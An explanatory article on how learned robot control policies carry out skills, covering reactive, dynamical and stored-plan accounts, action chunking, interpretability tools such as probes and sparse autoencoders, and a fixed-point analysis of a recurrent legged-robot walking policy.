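# How Learned Robot Control Policies Represent and Carry Out Skills

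## Learned control policies and three descriptions of a skill

A robot control policy is a function that turns what a robot senses into commands for its motors. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote these functions by hand. In a learned policy, the function is a neural network. Its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, come from training on human demonstrations or from trial and error. Robots with learned policies can walk, grasp cups and stack blocks. Each of these is a skill, meaning a repeatable way of achieving a physical result across a range of situations.

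Nobody programs the skill into the network by hand, so researchers have to find out what form it takes. They record the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and change them while the robot moves to see how the movement is affected. Psychology and robotics supply three older descriptions of what they might find. The skill could be a stored plan, a sequence of actions that was fixed during training and that the network plays out. It could be learned dynamics, a state whose evolution over time produces the movement. Or it could be a reactive mapping, where each action depends only on the current sensor readings.

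### A policy in a loop with a body

At each time step $t$, a policy receives an observation $o_t$, which may include camera images, joint angles, touch readings and a written instruction, and outputs an action $a_t$. The motors carry out the action, the body and the objects around it move, and the sensors deliver a new observation. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, organises the whole field around this closed loop. One of its running examples is a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp may have been poorly suited to the cup, or the command may have come late, and the failed grasp alone is not enough to identify the cause.

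Because a policy's actions affect what it observes next, a network that predicts recorded actions almost perfectly can still fail on the robot. A small error puts the arm somewhere the recordings never covered, and later errors add to the first. This loop also means that a skill depends partly on the body. A network with no memory can in principle keep a pair of legs walking, because the leg angles in each observation already indicate the phase of the stride.

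Policies also differ in the actions they output. Some output torques or small displacements. Others output a target position, and a low-level controller, which is a simple, fast feedback loop close to the motor, drives the joint there.

The plainest policy is a feedforward network: the observation passes through the layers once, and nothing survives to the next step. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state $h$, a list of numbers that carries over from step to step. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of how brains and network models control movement, give a common form:

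$$\tau \dot{u} = -u + W_h h + W_s s + b_h + \text{noise}, \qquad h = \sigma(u), \qquad a = W_o h + b_o$$

Here $s$ is the input, $u$ is the running total inside each unit, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $\tau$ sets how fast the state can change. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The term $W_h h$ feeds the state back into itself. Without it, the state would hold only a fading trace of recent inputs.

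A feedforward network can also take a long window of past observations as input. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that such policies typically do very poorly. They suspect this is because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the window, while the number of demonstrations stays small.

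Most current policies for robot arms output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, before they take in another observation. A diffusion policy makes the chunk out of noise. It begins with a chunk $A^{(N)}$ of random numbers. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates how much of that chunk is noise, given the observation, and the policy removes a portion of it:

$$A^{(n-1)} = \alpha_n\left(A^{(n)} - \gamma_n\,\epsilon_\theta(A^{(n)}, o_t, n)\right) + \sigma_n z$$

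The numbers $\alpha_n$, $\gamma_n$ and $\sigma_n$ follow a preset schedule, and $z$ is a little fresh noise. After $N$ rounds, $A^{(0)}$ is the chunk that the robot executes. Flow-matching policies work similarly. The network learns a velocity $v_\theta$, and the policy follows $dA/d\lambda = v_\theta(A, o_t, \lambda)$ from noise at $\lambda = 0$ to a finished chunk at $\lambda = 1$. In both cases, all the iterations take place between one observation and the chunk that follows it. The next call normally starts from new noise, so the iterations don't normally carry memory from one call to the next.

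A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model and trained to output robot actions. Some VLAs have no separate part for generating movements. OpenVLA, an openly released model from 2024, outputs actions as tokens, as a language model outputs words. Gao and colleagues note that its visual part combines two pretrained image encoders. Other VLAs, such as π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, have an action expert, a separate part that generates movements from what the vision-language part computes. π0's action expert does this by flow matching. With this division, researchers can look for a skill in either part and separately record or overwrite what each part computes.

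### What training asks for

Imitation learning, in its usual form of behavioural cloning, treats control as prediction. People demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and training finds the policy $\pi$ that makes the demonstrated actions most probable:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{(o_t, a_t)} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$$

For a policy with chunks of length $k$, the target $a_t$ becomes the whole sequence $(a_t, \dots, a_{t+k-1})$ that the demonstrator produced after $o_t$.

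Reinforcement learning uses no demonstrations. The designer writes a reward $r$, for instance for forward speed, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. In the version that Almani and colleagues describe, a second network learns $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It does so by enforcing consistency between neighbouring moments, $Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_t + \gamma Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})]$. The policy's weights $\theta$ then move along

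$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\right]$$

In words: find the change in the action that would raise $Q$, then change the weights so that the network outputs that action.

Both objectives measure only behaviour. Neither contains a term for plans, memories or goals, so two networks with the same score may work quite differently internally.

### The three descriptions as formulas

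For a reactive mapping,

$$a_t = f(o_t)$$

The same observation always gives the same action (or, in a policy with randomness, the same distribution of actions), whatever happened before.

For learned dynamics,

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, o_t), \qquad a_t = G(h_t)$$

The function $F$ carries the state forward, and $G$ reads the action off the state. For a stored plan,

$$(a_1, \dots, a_H) = R(o_0)$$

The first observation selects a sequence of $H$ actions, and nothing that happens afterwards alters it.

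The second formula is broad enough to include the other two. If $h$ holds a copy of the latest observation, the formula describes a reactive mapping with a delay of one step. If $h$ holds a list of actions and a counter, and $F$ advances the counter, it describes a stored plan. A hidden state is therefore not enough to show that a skill consists of learned dynamics. The way the state evolves must also help produce the movement. The state should evolve on its own, and displacing it should change the movement in a way that $F$ explains.

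Neuroscience has good examples of this. When monkeys turn a hand-held pedal, activity in their motor cortex follows an ellipse, which Almani and colleagues interpret as a limit cycle, a closed orbit to which nearby states return. Faster pedalling gives another ellipse, stacked beside the first. Recurrent networks trained to produce the monkeys' muscle activity showed the same stacked ellipses. In mice waiting to lick left or right, activity in a frontal motor area was briefly disturbed with light, and it either returned quickly to where it had been or crossed over to the other choice. This is expected if there are two attractors, states towards which neighbouring states move. Researchers can also solve for such states directly in an artificial network, a method called fixed-point analysis.

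A skill's dynamics can involve both the network and the body. Suppose a policy with no memory moves the hand half the remaining distance to a cup at every step. The hand's distance from the cup then follows $d_{t+1} = d_t/2$, so the cup is an attractor of the loop formed by the network and the body, even though the network alone has no dynamics. Both "reactive" and "dynamic" correctly describe this skill, with "reactive" referring to the network and "dynamic" to the whole system.

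The formula for a stored plan conceals a different ambiguity, because $R$ gives no hint of how the list came about. In a stored plan, training fixed the sequence and the observation merely retrieves it. A constructed plan is a sequence worked out at run time for the present situation, and revised if it would fail. One way to construct a plan uses a forward model, a predictor $p_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ of what each action will lead to. Chaining such predictions shows where a whole sequence would end, and the planner picks the sequence most likely to end at the goal:

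$$A^* = \arg\max_A P(\text{goal} \mid s_0, A)$$

The theoretical paper *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) defines a kind of action chunk similar to this. The rule for producing a chunk is to run a one-step policy inside a dynamics model for $\ell$ steps and output the resulting $\ell$ actions. Plain retrieval could produce the same chunk as this simulation.

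Researchers can partly test whether a robot is following a stored plan or constructing one by placing an obstacle where no demonstration had one. A robot that constructs its plan will change course before contact instead of hitting the obstacle, as it would with a stored plan. But a network trained with many obstacles may have learned to go round new ones by interpolation, without predicting anything. Showing that the network constructs plans therefore also requires internal evidence, such as activations that encode states the robot has not reached yet, or signs of search among alternatives.

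### Motor programs and robots without plans

Steven Keele gave the classic statement of the stored plan in psychology in 1968. He defined a motor program as a set of muscle commands that is "structured before a movement sequence begins" and lets the entire sequence run "uninfluenced by peripheral feedback". *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* quotes this definition and adds that people can still alter or cancel an action under way, even when its program is complete. Two observations supported Keele's idea. Fast movements finish before feedback could guide them, and monkeys that had lost sensation in a limb could still point with it.

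If every movement needed its own program, however, memory would have to hold an enormous number of programs, and nobody could make a movement they had never practised. Richard Schmidt's schema theory of 1975 addressed both problems. As *Variability of Practice, Information Processing, and Decision Making* describes it, a generalized motor program serves a whole class of movements. It fixes the order of the parts, their relative timing and their relative force. The person sets parameters such as overall speed and force for each movement. In the notation above, $R$ stores one shape and scales it according to $o_0$. Such a program can adjust for a cup that is further away before the reach begins, but not for one that moves during the reach.

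The best-known version of the opposing view comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT. He built mobile robots from layers of simple behaviours that tied sensing closely to action, a design called the subsumption architecture, and in 1991 he published a paper called "Intelligence without representation". Readers took him to mean that a robot should contain no representation of the world at all. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study with the same title, reproduces his reply. Brooks said he had rejected traditional artificial intelligence's representation schemes and explicit representations of goals inside the machine, but allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". His position was therefore less strict than the formula $a_t = f(o_t)$.

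### A hand, a cup and ten steps

A small example shows what each description predicts. A hand must move along a line from 0 cm to a cup at 20 cm in ten steps. The observation contains the hand's position $x_t$, the cup's position $c_t$ and the number of steps remaining $n_t$.

The reactive rule divides the visible distance by the steps left:

$$a_t = \frac{c_t - x_t}{n_t}$$

At the start this gives 20/10 = 2 cm. After one step it gives 18/9, again 2 cm, and so on to the cup. The stored plan is a list of ten steps of 2 cm. The third mechanism, a remembered-goal attractor, writes the cup's position into memory at the first observation, $g = 20$, and never updates it. It moves by $(g - x_t)/n_t$. In the general formula, $h$ holds $g$ together with the latest readings of the hand and the countdown. (The example lets the network take in the current reading before it acts, a shift of one step against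 the formula.)

All three produce ten steps of 2 cm, so we can't tell them apart without disturbing the reach. Suppose the disturbance comes after step 5, when the hand is at 10 cm.

First, someone pushes the hand back from 10 cm to 5 cm. The reactive rule now computes a step of (20 − 5)/5 = 3 cm, and five of these steps reach the cup on time. The attractor does the same because its stored goal is still correct. The stored list has only five steps of 2 cm left, so the hand stops at 15 cm, 5 cm short of the cup.

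If someone instead moves the cup to 30 cm, the reactive rule computes (30 − 10)/5 = 4 cm and reaches the cup's new position. The list still ends at 20 cm, where the cup used to be, and so does the attractor, because nothing updated $g$.

Finally, suppose we don't move the hand or cup but set every stored number in the network to zero. The reactive rule has no stored numbers, so the hand still continues to 20 cm. The remaining entries of the list become 0, so the hand stays at 10 cm. The attractor's goal becomes 0 cm, so it computes (0 − 10)/5 = −2 cm and moves the hand back to where it started.

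| Mechanism | No disturbance | Hand pushed back 5 cm | Cup moved to 30 cm | Memory cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive rule | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Stored list of 2 cm steps | 20 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Remembered-goal attractor | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Stored list of positions, with low-level controller | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

*Position of the hand in centimetres after ten steps. Each disturbance comes after step 5.*

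The first complication, shown in the last row of the table, is that a robot that recovers from a push may still be playing back a recording. Suppose the plan stores positions (2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 cm), and a low-level controller is strong enough to drive the hand to each one in a single step. The push leaves the hand at 5 cm, the next stored position is 12 cm, and the controller makes up the difference in one step. This mechanism reaches the same final position as the attractor in every column, but by a different route. After the push, the stored positions take the hand through 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 cm, whereas the attractor takes it through 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20 cm.

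The memory test has its own limitation, because clearing activations erases the running copy of the plan but not the weights. A network would lose nothing if its weights encoded the list and it tracked its place using the countdown in the observation. An attractor network that rewrites the goal whenever its memory is blank would also recover. The rule that halves the distance at every step does not need the countdown, and if undisturbed it ends 0.02 cm short of the cup after ten steps.

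Engineers have used mechanisms of the third kind for decades. Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi (2026), in *Movement Primitives in Robotics*, survey more than 700 papers on movement primitives, reusable units of motion that robots usually learn from demonstrations. The best-known type, the dynamic movement primitive, is a damped spring with an extra push:

$$\tau \dot{v} = a_z\left(\beta_z (g - x) - v\right) + (g - x_0)\,f(s), \qquad \tau \dot{x} = v$$

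The spring pulls the joint position $x$ towards a goal $g$, and setting $\beta_z = a_z/4$ makes it settle quickly without overshooting. The forcing term $f$ shapes the movement. To learn it, the engineer takes one recorded demonstration, subtracts what the spring alone would have done, and fits the remainder with a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions. The variable $s$ acts as a clock that shrinks to zero by the end of the movement. The forcing term shrinks to zero with it, so the spring alone pulls the joint the rest of the way to $g$.

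This design is a hybrid because the movement's shape is a stored pattern that a clock plays out, while its end point is an attractor. Gutierrez and colleagues also distinguish time-driven primitives from those that depend only on the current state. Time-driven primitives need only simple controllers and scale well to many joints. State-dependent primitives often need more complex nonlinear policies, so they have mostly been limited to a few dimensions, such as the hand's position in space.

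### Action chunks

The second complication is that a policy that outputs chunks behaves like a stored plan within each chunk and like a reactive mapping between chunks. Suppose the hand's policy outputs five steps at a time, and someone pushes the hand back 5 cm after step 2, from 4 cm to −1 cm. The robot still executes the remaining three steps of 2 cm and is at 5 cm after step 5. The policy then receives a new observation and outputs a new chunk of five 3 cm steps, and the hand arrives on time. If the same push comes after step 7 instead, the hand drops from 14 to 9 cm, executes its last three steps and is at 15 cm, short of the target, when time runs out. Because the result depends on when the push happens, anyone who tests a chunked policy by disturbing it has to report the chunk length and the timing of the disturbance.

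The formula $R$ applies within a chunk only in that the robot ignores new observations. The network may have retrieved the five actions or computed them for the situation.

In practice, chunks help a great deal, even though they make the robot act on stale information. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm with 50 human demonstrations each, Lazzati and colleagues measured a success rate of 68.9% for single-step policies and 89.2% for chunks. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) compares single-step policies with 24-step chunks on another set of tasks, where the single-step policies fail almost completely.

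An experiment by Lazzati and colleagues counts against the idea that skills are stored plans and that interrupting them hurts performance. They ran their policy with a delay, so that at every step the network computed one new action from an observation made several steps earlier, $a_t = f(o_{t-d})$. This policy does not play out a sequence of actions, yet it succeeded on 94.0% of LIBERO-90 episodes, more than the policy that executed actions in chunks.

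Part of the reason is that human demonstrators pause. In one task, the arm moves down to a drawer, grasps the handle and pulls. Demonstrators wait at the handle for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip. During the pause the observation barely changes, but the correct action switches from waiting to pulling. A purely reactive policy cannot count the steps, so it learns to wait with some probability and pull with some probability. An older observation, from before the arm stopped, still shows how long ago the arm reached the handle. Across LIBERO-90, the observation from ten steps back best predicted the demonstrator's current action.

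A second part is how errors grow. Suppose a policy makes errors of size $\epsilon$ on the demonstrator's own states. In the smooth, deterministic setting that Lazzati and colleagues analyse, the loss over $H$ steps can grow as $2^H\epsilon$ for a single-step policy, whereas chunks of length $k$ limit it to the order of $(k+1)^{H/k}\epsilon$. With ten steps and chunks of five, constants aside, the loss is limited to $36\epsilon$ with chunks but can reach $1{,}024\epsilon$ without them. The delayed policy gets the same bound as the chunked one because both act on earlier observations, made when the robot had drifted less. When actions are target positions, errors grow only with the square of $H$. This agrees with the reaching example, where the stored positions worked despite the push.

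Delay explains only part of the advantage of chunks. On Tool Hang, a precise assembly task from the Robomimic benchmark, single-step policies succeeded in 28.0% of episodes, the best delayed policy in 51.6% and chunks in 75.2%. The researchers' explanation is that a chunked policy learns to predict the same action from many different moments in the past and so behaves like an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel. When they chose the delay at random at every step, success rose to 71.8%, close to the chunks, again without playing out a sequence. A randomly delayed policy also does well in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, though not as well as chunks. The advantage of chunks is therefore weak evidence for stored plans, because most of it remains when the robot never plays a chunk.

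The other half of the description, "reactive between chunks", also needs care. In the reaching example, each new chunk corrected the push perfectly because the rule was written to do so, but a trained network isn't guaranteed to do the same. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to the action at many different states and measured whether the error then grew or shrank, first with the rest of the chunk replayed and then with the policy producing a new chunk. Neither consistently shrank the error, and where replaying made it grow, replanning rarely made it clearly shrink. This is the work of one independent researcher and has yet to be replicated, but it is true that a policy can respond to every new observation and still respond badly. Goyal recommends training recovery explicitly.

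Some designers have the policy shift between reactive control and executing chunks during a task. *Improving Generative Behavior Cloning via Self-Guidance and Adaptive Chunking* (2025) observes that chunks are much less useful in noisy settings, where the robot has to respond quickly. Its method computes a new chunk and compares it with the actions still in the queue. If the two agree closely enough, the robot continues with the queued actions; otherwise, it switches to the new ones. The policy is therefore close to reactive in the precise phases of a task and executes its chunks with little interruption elsewhere.

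### Tools for looking inside

Two rows in the table of outcomes have identical numbers, so pushing the robot and moving the cup cannot always distinguish one mechanism from another. Because real policies have far more than four candidate mechanisms, researchers also use methods that work on the activations.

A linear probe tests whether some quantity $y$, such as the cup's position, is readable from the activations $h$. The researcher records $h$ and $y$ over many episodes and fits

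$$\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$$

by choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise the squared error $\sum (y - \hat{y})^2$. The score that counts comes from episodes that played no part in the fit. It also needs a baseline. If the joint angles are already in the observation, a probe that finds them one layer further in has shown very little, so a careful study runs the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network. A poor score does not prove absence either, because the network may hold the quantity in a form that no straight line fits.

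A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for recurring patterns without labels. It rewrites the activations as a longer list $z$ in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second keeps few entries of $z$ active. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction in activation space. Researchers then look at when a feature is active and try to name it, perhaps "gripper closing". They also have to check whether it appears in many episodes or only one.

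Probes and SAEs describe activations. The remaining tools change them. Activation injection takes two runs. The researcher records the activations of a source run, then starts a target run with a different task or scene and overwrites its activations at the same place in the network:

$$h_t^{\text{target}} \leftarrow h_t^{\text{source}}$$

If the robot now carries out the source task, the overwritten activations were enough to determine the behaviour.

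How much that proves depends on what the researcher injects. For example, a researcher could record all the activations of the purely reactive hand during a normal reach, in which every step is 2 cm, and inject the whole recording into a run where the hand starts at 5 cm. Each step would again be 2 cm, and the hand would end at 25 cm, 5 cm past the cup. The policy stores no plan, and the list of steps comes from the experimenter's recording, but from outside the hand would appear to follow a stored plan without responding to the world. Injecting activations at a single moment, or in one part of the network while the rest still receives fresh observations, is a harder test.

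Ablation removes something and measures what breaks. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

takes out whatever the activations contain along $v$. A cruder version sets chosen units to zero. A gentler one sets them to their average value, which keeps the network nearer to the conditions of its training. Steering adds something instead:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The researcher might obtain $v$ by subtracting the average activations during slow reaches from the average during fast ones, or use the direction of an SAE feature. If the arm speeds up as $\alpha$ grows, the direction influences speed. Large values of $\alpha$ push the network into states that did not occur in training, where almost any policy performs poorly, so a random direction of the same size is a useful control.

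### Decodable and used

A probe can succeed perfectly on information that has no influence on the robot. Two numbers are enough to show it. Let the hidden state of the reaching policy be

$$h_t = (m_t,\; c_t)$$

where $m_t$ is the step the hand should make next, which an earlier layer has computed from the observation, and $c_t$ is a copy of the cup's position. The output layer is

$$a_t = 1 \cdot m_t + 0 \cdot c_t$$

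At the start, $h_0 = (2, 20)$ and the hand moves 2 cm. A linear probe with weights $(0, 1)$ recovers the cup's position exactly from the hidden state. Overwriting the second number with 30 or 0 leaves the action at 2 cm. Overwriting the first number with 0 stops the hand.

Such a case is easy to misread because the policy does respond to the cup. If the real cup is moved to 30 cm after step 5, the earlier layer computes $m = 4$ and the hand follows. A researcher who sees this, and who has also decoded the cup's position from the hidden state, may wrongly conclude that the hand is following the decoded number. Changing that number while leaving the real cup in place reveals the mistake.

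The reverse mistake is also possible in a recurrent network. Neuroscientists call activity output-null when it lies in directions that the readout to the muscles ignores. Almani and colleagues describe experiments in which an animal knows where it must reach but has to wait for a signal. During the wait, activity in the motor cortex already predicts the coming movement but lies in output-null directions, which would explain why the arm stays still. When the signal comes, activity is thought to shift into directions that drive the muscles.

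The two-number network can imitate this if $m$ stays at 0 during the wait and the signal then sets it to $c/10$ for the rest of the reach. Changing $c$ from 20 to 30 during the wait has no immediate effect, because the action is 0 either way, but after the signal the hand moves in steps of 3 cm instead of 2. Researchers therefore have to run the episode to its end before they can call an ablation or an overwritten number harmless.

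## A four-legged robot that walks with a recurrent network

Walking is a good skill for studying learned dynamics because it is repetitive and the robot has to keep going when pushed. A recurrent network could maintain the rhythm in its hidden state. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) looked for such a rhythm in networks they had trained to control a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged research robot. Most of their methods came from neuroscience.

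The policy receives 36 numbers at each step: the body's velocities and orientation, the commanded velocities, and the angle and speed of each of the 12 joints. The inputs include no clock signal. Two feedforward layers process these numbers and pass the result to an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network whose gates control what it keeps and overwrites. The LSTM has 128 cells with two numbers each, so its memory is 256 numbers. Fifty times a second, a final layer turns half of them into 12 joint torques.

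Training adjusts a recurrent network's weights by tracing each error back through a limited number of earlier steps. Rush and colleagues trained one network with a limit of 16 steps (320 milliseconds), another with a limit of 4 steps (80 milliseconds), and a feedforward network for comparison. They then pushed the walking robots sideways with forces of up to four times body weight and counted how many of 100 simulated robots recovered.

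The feedforward network did best until the researchers trained new versions with random pushes. These pushes were weak, at most 0.23 times body weight along each axis, but the 16-step network learned to recover reliably from forces of 3 times body weight on one side and 3.5 times on the other. The 4-step network recovered reliably from only 1.5 and 2.5 times body weight. The rest of the study uses the 16-step network as its example of a robust controller and the 4-step network as its example of a fragile one. Because there is only one network of each kind, any internal difference between them could be due to chance variation in training.

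### Fixed points

A fixed point is a state that the network's own update leaves unchanged as long as the input stays constant: $h^* = F(h^*, o)$. A memory of just two numbers, $x$ and $y$, is enough to show the main types. Suppose it updates as

$$x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t - 0.5x_t^3, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.5y_t$$

Setting $x_{t+1} = x_t$ gives $x = 0$, $1$ or $-1$, and $y$ must be 0, so there are three fixed points. The Jacobian describes what happens near each of them. It lists how much each number at the next step changes when we slightly change each number now:

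$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 - 1.5x^2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A small displacement $\delta$ from a fixed point becomes $J\delta$ one step later. The eigenvalues of $J$ are the factors by which it multiplies displacements along certain directions, and in this example they are its two diagonal entries. At $(0, 0)$ they are 1.5 and 0.5, so a small displacement along $x$ grows by half at each step and one along $y$ shrinks by half. This makes the point a saddle, which is stable in some directions and unstable in others. At $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ the eigenvalues are 0 and 0.5, so every small displacement shrinks and both points are attractors. A state that starts at $(0.1, 1)$, close to the saddle in the $x$ direction, is at about $(0.97, 0.01)$ seven steps later.

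In larger networks, eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case the displacement rotates as it grows or shrinks. It shrinks if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1 and grows if the magnitude is above 1.

The LSTM's 256-number memory is too large to solve for fixed points by hand, so Rush and colleagues searched for them with gradient descent. They held the LSTM's input at zero, started from many random states, and looked for states that barely change from one step to the next. They then grouped the results into distinct points and computed the eigenvalues at each.

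The robust network has three fixed points. As in the example, two are attractors and the third is a saddle between them, whose single unstable direction points towards the attractors. All three lie near the centre of the loop that the memory traces while the robot walks. When the researchers started the memory near these points and let it run without input, it spiralled into the attractors. The fragile network has seven fixed points: two attractors, four saddles and one marginally stable point, where displacements neither clearly grow nor shrink. Its attractors lie further from the centre of the walking loop than the robust network's do.

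Rush and colleagues connect this difference to how the robots stand. When all sensory input is zero and the command is to stand in place, the robust robot balances without moving its feet, while the fragile one keeps stepping on the spot. The feedforward layers add constant offsets, so sensor readings of zero still reach the LSTM as a small, constant input. The researchers expect that without these offsets both memories would settle at an attractor and both robots would stand still.

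### Pushes to the memory

A network that produces a rhythm on its own needs a limit cycle. The example above becomes one if we describe the state by its distance $r$ from the centre and its angle $\theta$:

$$r_{t+1} = 1.5r_t - 0.5r_t^3, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 36^\circ$$

The state now circles the centre at a distance of 1, once every ten steps. If we push it inwards to $r = 0.5$, the distance recovers to 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98 over the next three steps. If we instead push it 36° forwards along the circle, it permanently stays one step ahead of where it would have been. A limit cycle therefore corrects displacements away from the loop, while displacements along it remain as a shift in phase.

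Rush and colleagues tested the robust network for this pattern while the robot walked at 2 metres per second. They pushed the memory along its principal components, the directions in which it varies most, and it returned to its usual loop in less than half a gait cycle. A push along the direction in which the memory was already moving left the gait ahead of or behind schedule. The same push at a later moment, when it was perpendicular to that motion, had almost no effect. A push along the fourth principal component had little impact even though it also lay partly along the motion, so direction alone does not explain how much a push affects the gait.

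These results show that the memory influences the legs, because changing a memory that only recorded the stride would not shift it. They don't show that the memory generates the stride, because a feedforward policy, which has no memory, could produce a similar shift. Overwriting its activations for one step would send the wrong torques to the legs for that step, and the body could then resume its stride at a different phase.

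A network's memory can cycle, and return to that cycle after a disturbance, without generating a rhythm of its own. For example, suppose the memory follows $h_{t+1} = 0.5h_t + o_t$, where the input $o_t$ alternates between 1 and −1. The memory settles into alternating between 2/3 and −2/3, and any displacement from this cycle halves at every step. If the input stays at zero, the memory fades to zero. A walking robot's sensor readings repeat with every stride, so they could drive the memory in the same way.

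### Whether the rhythm belongs to the network

Biology has two standard accounts of rhythmic movement, and they differ on exactly this question. A central pattern generator is a neural circuit that produces a rhythm without any rhythm in its input. Baydin (2008), in *Evolution of central pattern generators*, notes that such circuits in many animals continue their rhythm even in isolation from external stimuli. He gives equations for a simple version, in which two neurons take turns. For neuron 1,

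$$\tau \dot{u}_1 = u_0 - u_1 - w y_2 - \beta v_1, \qquad \tau' \dot{v}_1 = -v_1 + y_1, \qquad y_1 = \max(0, u_1)$$

and neuron 2 follows the same equations with the indices swapped. A constant drive $u_0$ excites both neurons. The more active one suppresses the other through $w$, but its own fatigue $v$ builds up until it weakens and the other takes over. Baydin used four of these pairs to control the hips and knees of a two-legged walker. An evolutionary algorithm chose the connections between the pairs and the strength of the feedback from the body. This feedback brings the rhythm into step with the legs, a process known as entrainment.

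A chain reflex needs no pattern generator because each movement produces the sensation that triggers the next one. If that sensation is missing, the next movement doesn't start. In walking, the foot's contact with the ground starts the backward push, and the angle of the hip at the end of the push starts the forward swing.

| | Sensory input removed | Memory set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Central pattern generator | Rhythm continues | Rhythm stops or restarts |
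| Chain reflex | Rhythm stops | Rhythm continues |
| Robust ANYmal network | Robot stands still | No result given |
| Fragile ANYmal network | Robot steps on the spot | Robot keeps walking |

*What the two accounts predict, and what Rush and colleagues report.*

The robust network looks more like part of a chain reflex than like a pattern generator, because its activity stops when the sensory input does. But the test set all of the policy's inputs to zero, including the commanded velocity, and this weakens the evidence because it also tells the robot not to walk. Baydin's oscillator would stop oscillating too if we set its drive $u_0$ to zero. The fixed-point search doesn't settle the question either, because it would miss a limit cycle elsewhere in the memory. A fairer experiment would keep the command at 2 metres per second, hold the sensor readings constant, and check whether the memory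 still cycles.

The fragile network is harder to classify. If its sensor readings really were zero while it stepped on the spot, the rhythm must have come from the network, as in a pattern generator. Yet it also keeps walking when its memory is set to zero, which Rush and colleagues take to mean that it relies more on its senses and less on recurrence. They state this result in their abstract without data, and don't specify whether they cleared the memory once or at every step. If they cleared it only once, the network could have refilled it from the next few observations.

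The feedforward benchmark is stronger evidence, because it walked and withstood pushes with no memory and no clock. So for this robot, the loop of policy and body can produce a walking rhythm without memory in the network. Baydin also mentions mechanisms that walk down slopes with no policy, driven only by gravity. *Kick control* (2018) analyses simple wheeled robots in which rest is a fixed point of the whole sensorimotor loop. When this point becomes unstable, the robot starts to roll back and forth.

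Neuroscientists also have to separate what a circuit contributes to behaviour from what the body contributes. Webster-Wood, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Control for Multifunctionality*, review models of the feeding circuit of the sea slug *Aplysia*. A detailed model of the circuit without a body generated activity like that seen during eating and rejecting food, but it could not distinguish biting from swallowing, partly because it left out some of the neurons that switch between behaviours. It also had no feedback from the mouth, which Webster-Wood and colleagues think may be critical for robust feeding.

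*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the memory and the environment as one system with joint state $(s_t, h_t)$. The researchers trained recurrent policies on mazes and video games that restart after each episode, while the memory carries over. In trained policies, the memory settled into closed loops. To test whether these loops attract nearby trajectories, the researchers ran pairs of nearly identical episodes and measured the distance $\delta_t$ between them. The average of $\log(\delta_{t+1}/\delta_t)$ was mostly negative, so the paired runs drew together, whereas in untrained networks they drew apart.

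Li and colleagues also replayed recorded observations to the network until its memory settled into a loop. They kept only the loops whose actions would have produced those same observations. This check could be useful for studying walking, because it distinguishes loops that the network and the world sustain together from loops that any repeating input can drive. But the restarts in Li and colleagues' tasks help impose the rhythm, and they leave continuous control for future work.

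### Smooth paths through memory

In a companion study of the same simulated robot, Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023), in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, examined the shape of the memory's path. If a network's state alone determines where it goes next, the path can't pass through the same place twice in different directions. Tangling measures how close a path comes to doing so:

$$Q(t) = \max_{t'} \frac{\lVert \dot{x}_t - \dot{x}_{t'} \rVert^2}{\lVert x_t - x_{t'} \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

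The numerator is the squared difference between the velocities at two moments, and the denominator is the squared distance between the positions plus a small $\varepsilon$ to avoid division by zero. For the circle $(\cos t, \sin t)$ with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $Q$ never exceeds 0.98. The figure-eight $(\sin t, \sin 2t)$ crosses itself at the origin with velocities $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 2)$, so $Q$ there is $4/0.1 = 40$.

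The robot's memory and motors differed in the same way. When it walked forwards at 2 metres per second, the memory traced a nearly circular path, while the 12 torques traced a figure-eight. The torques were also more tangled than the memory when the robot walked backwards, walked sideways or turned. At seven forward speeds between 0.8 and 2 metres per second, the memory traced separate ellipses that could be stacked along a single speed axis.

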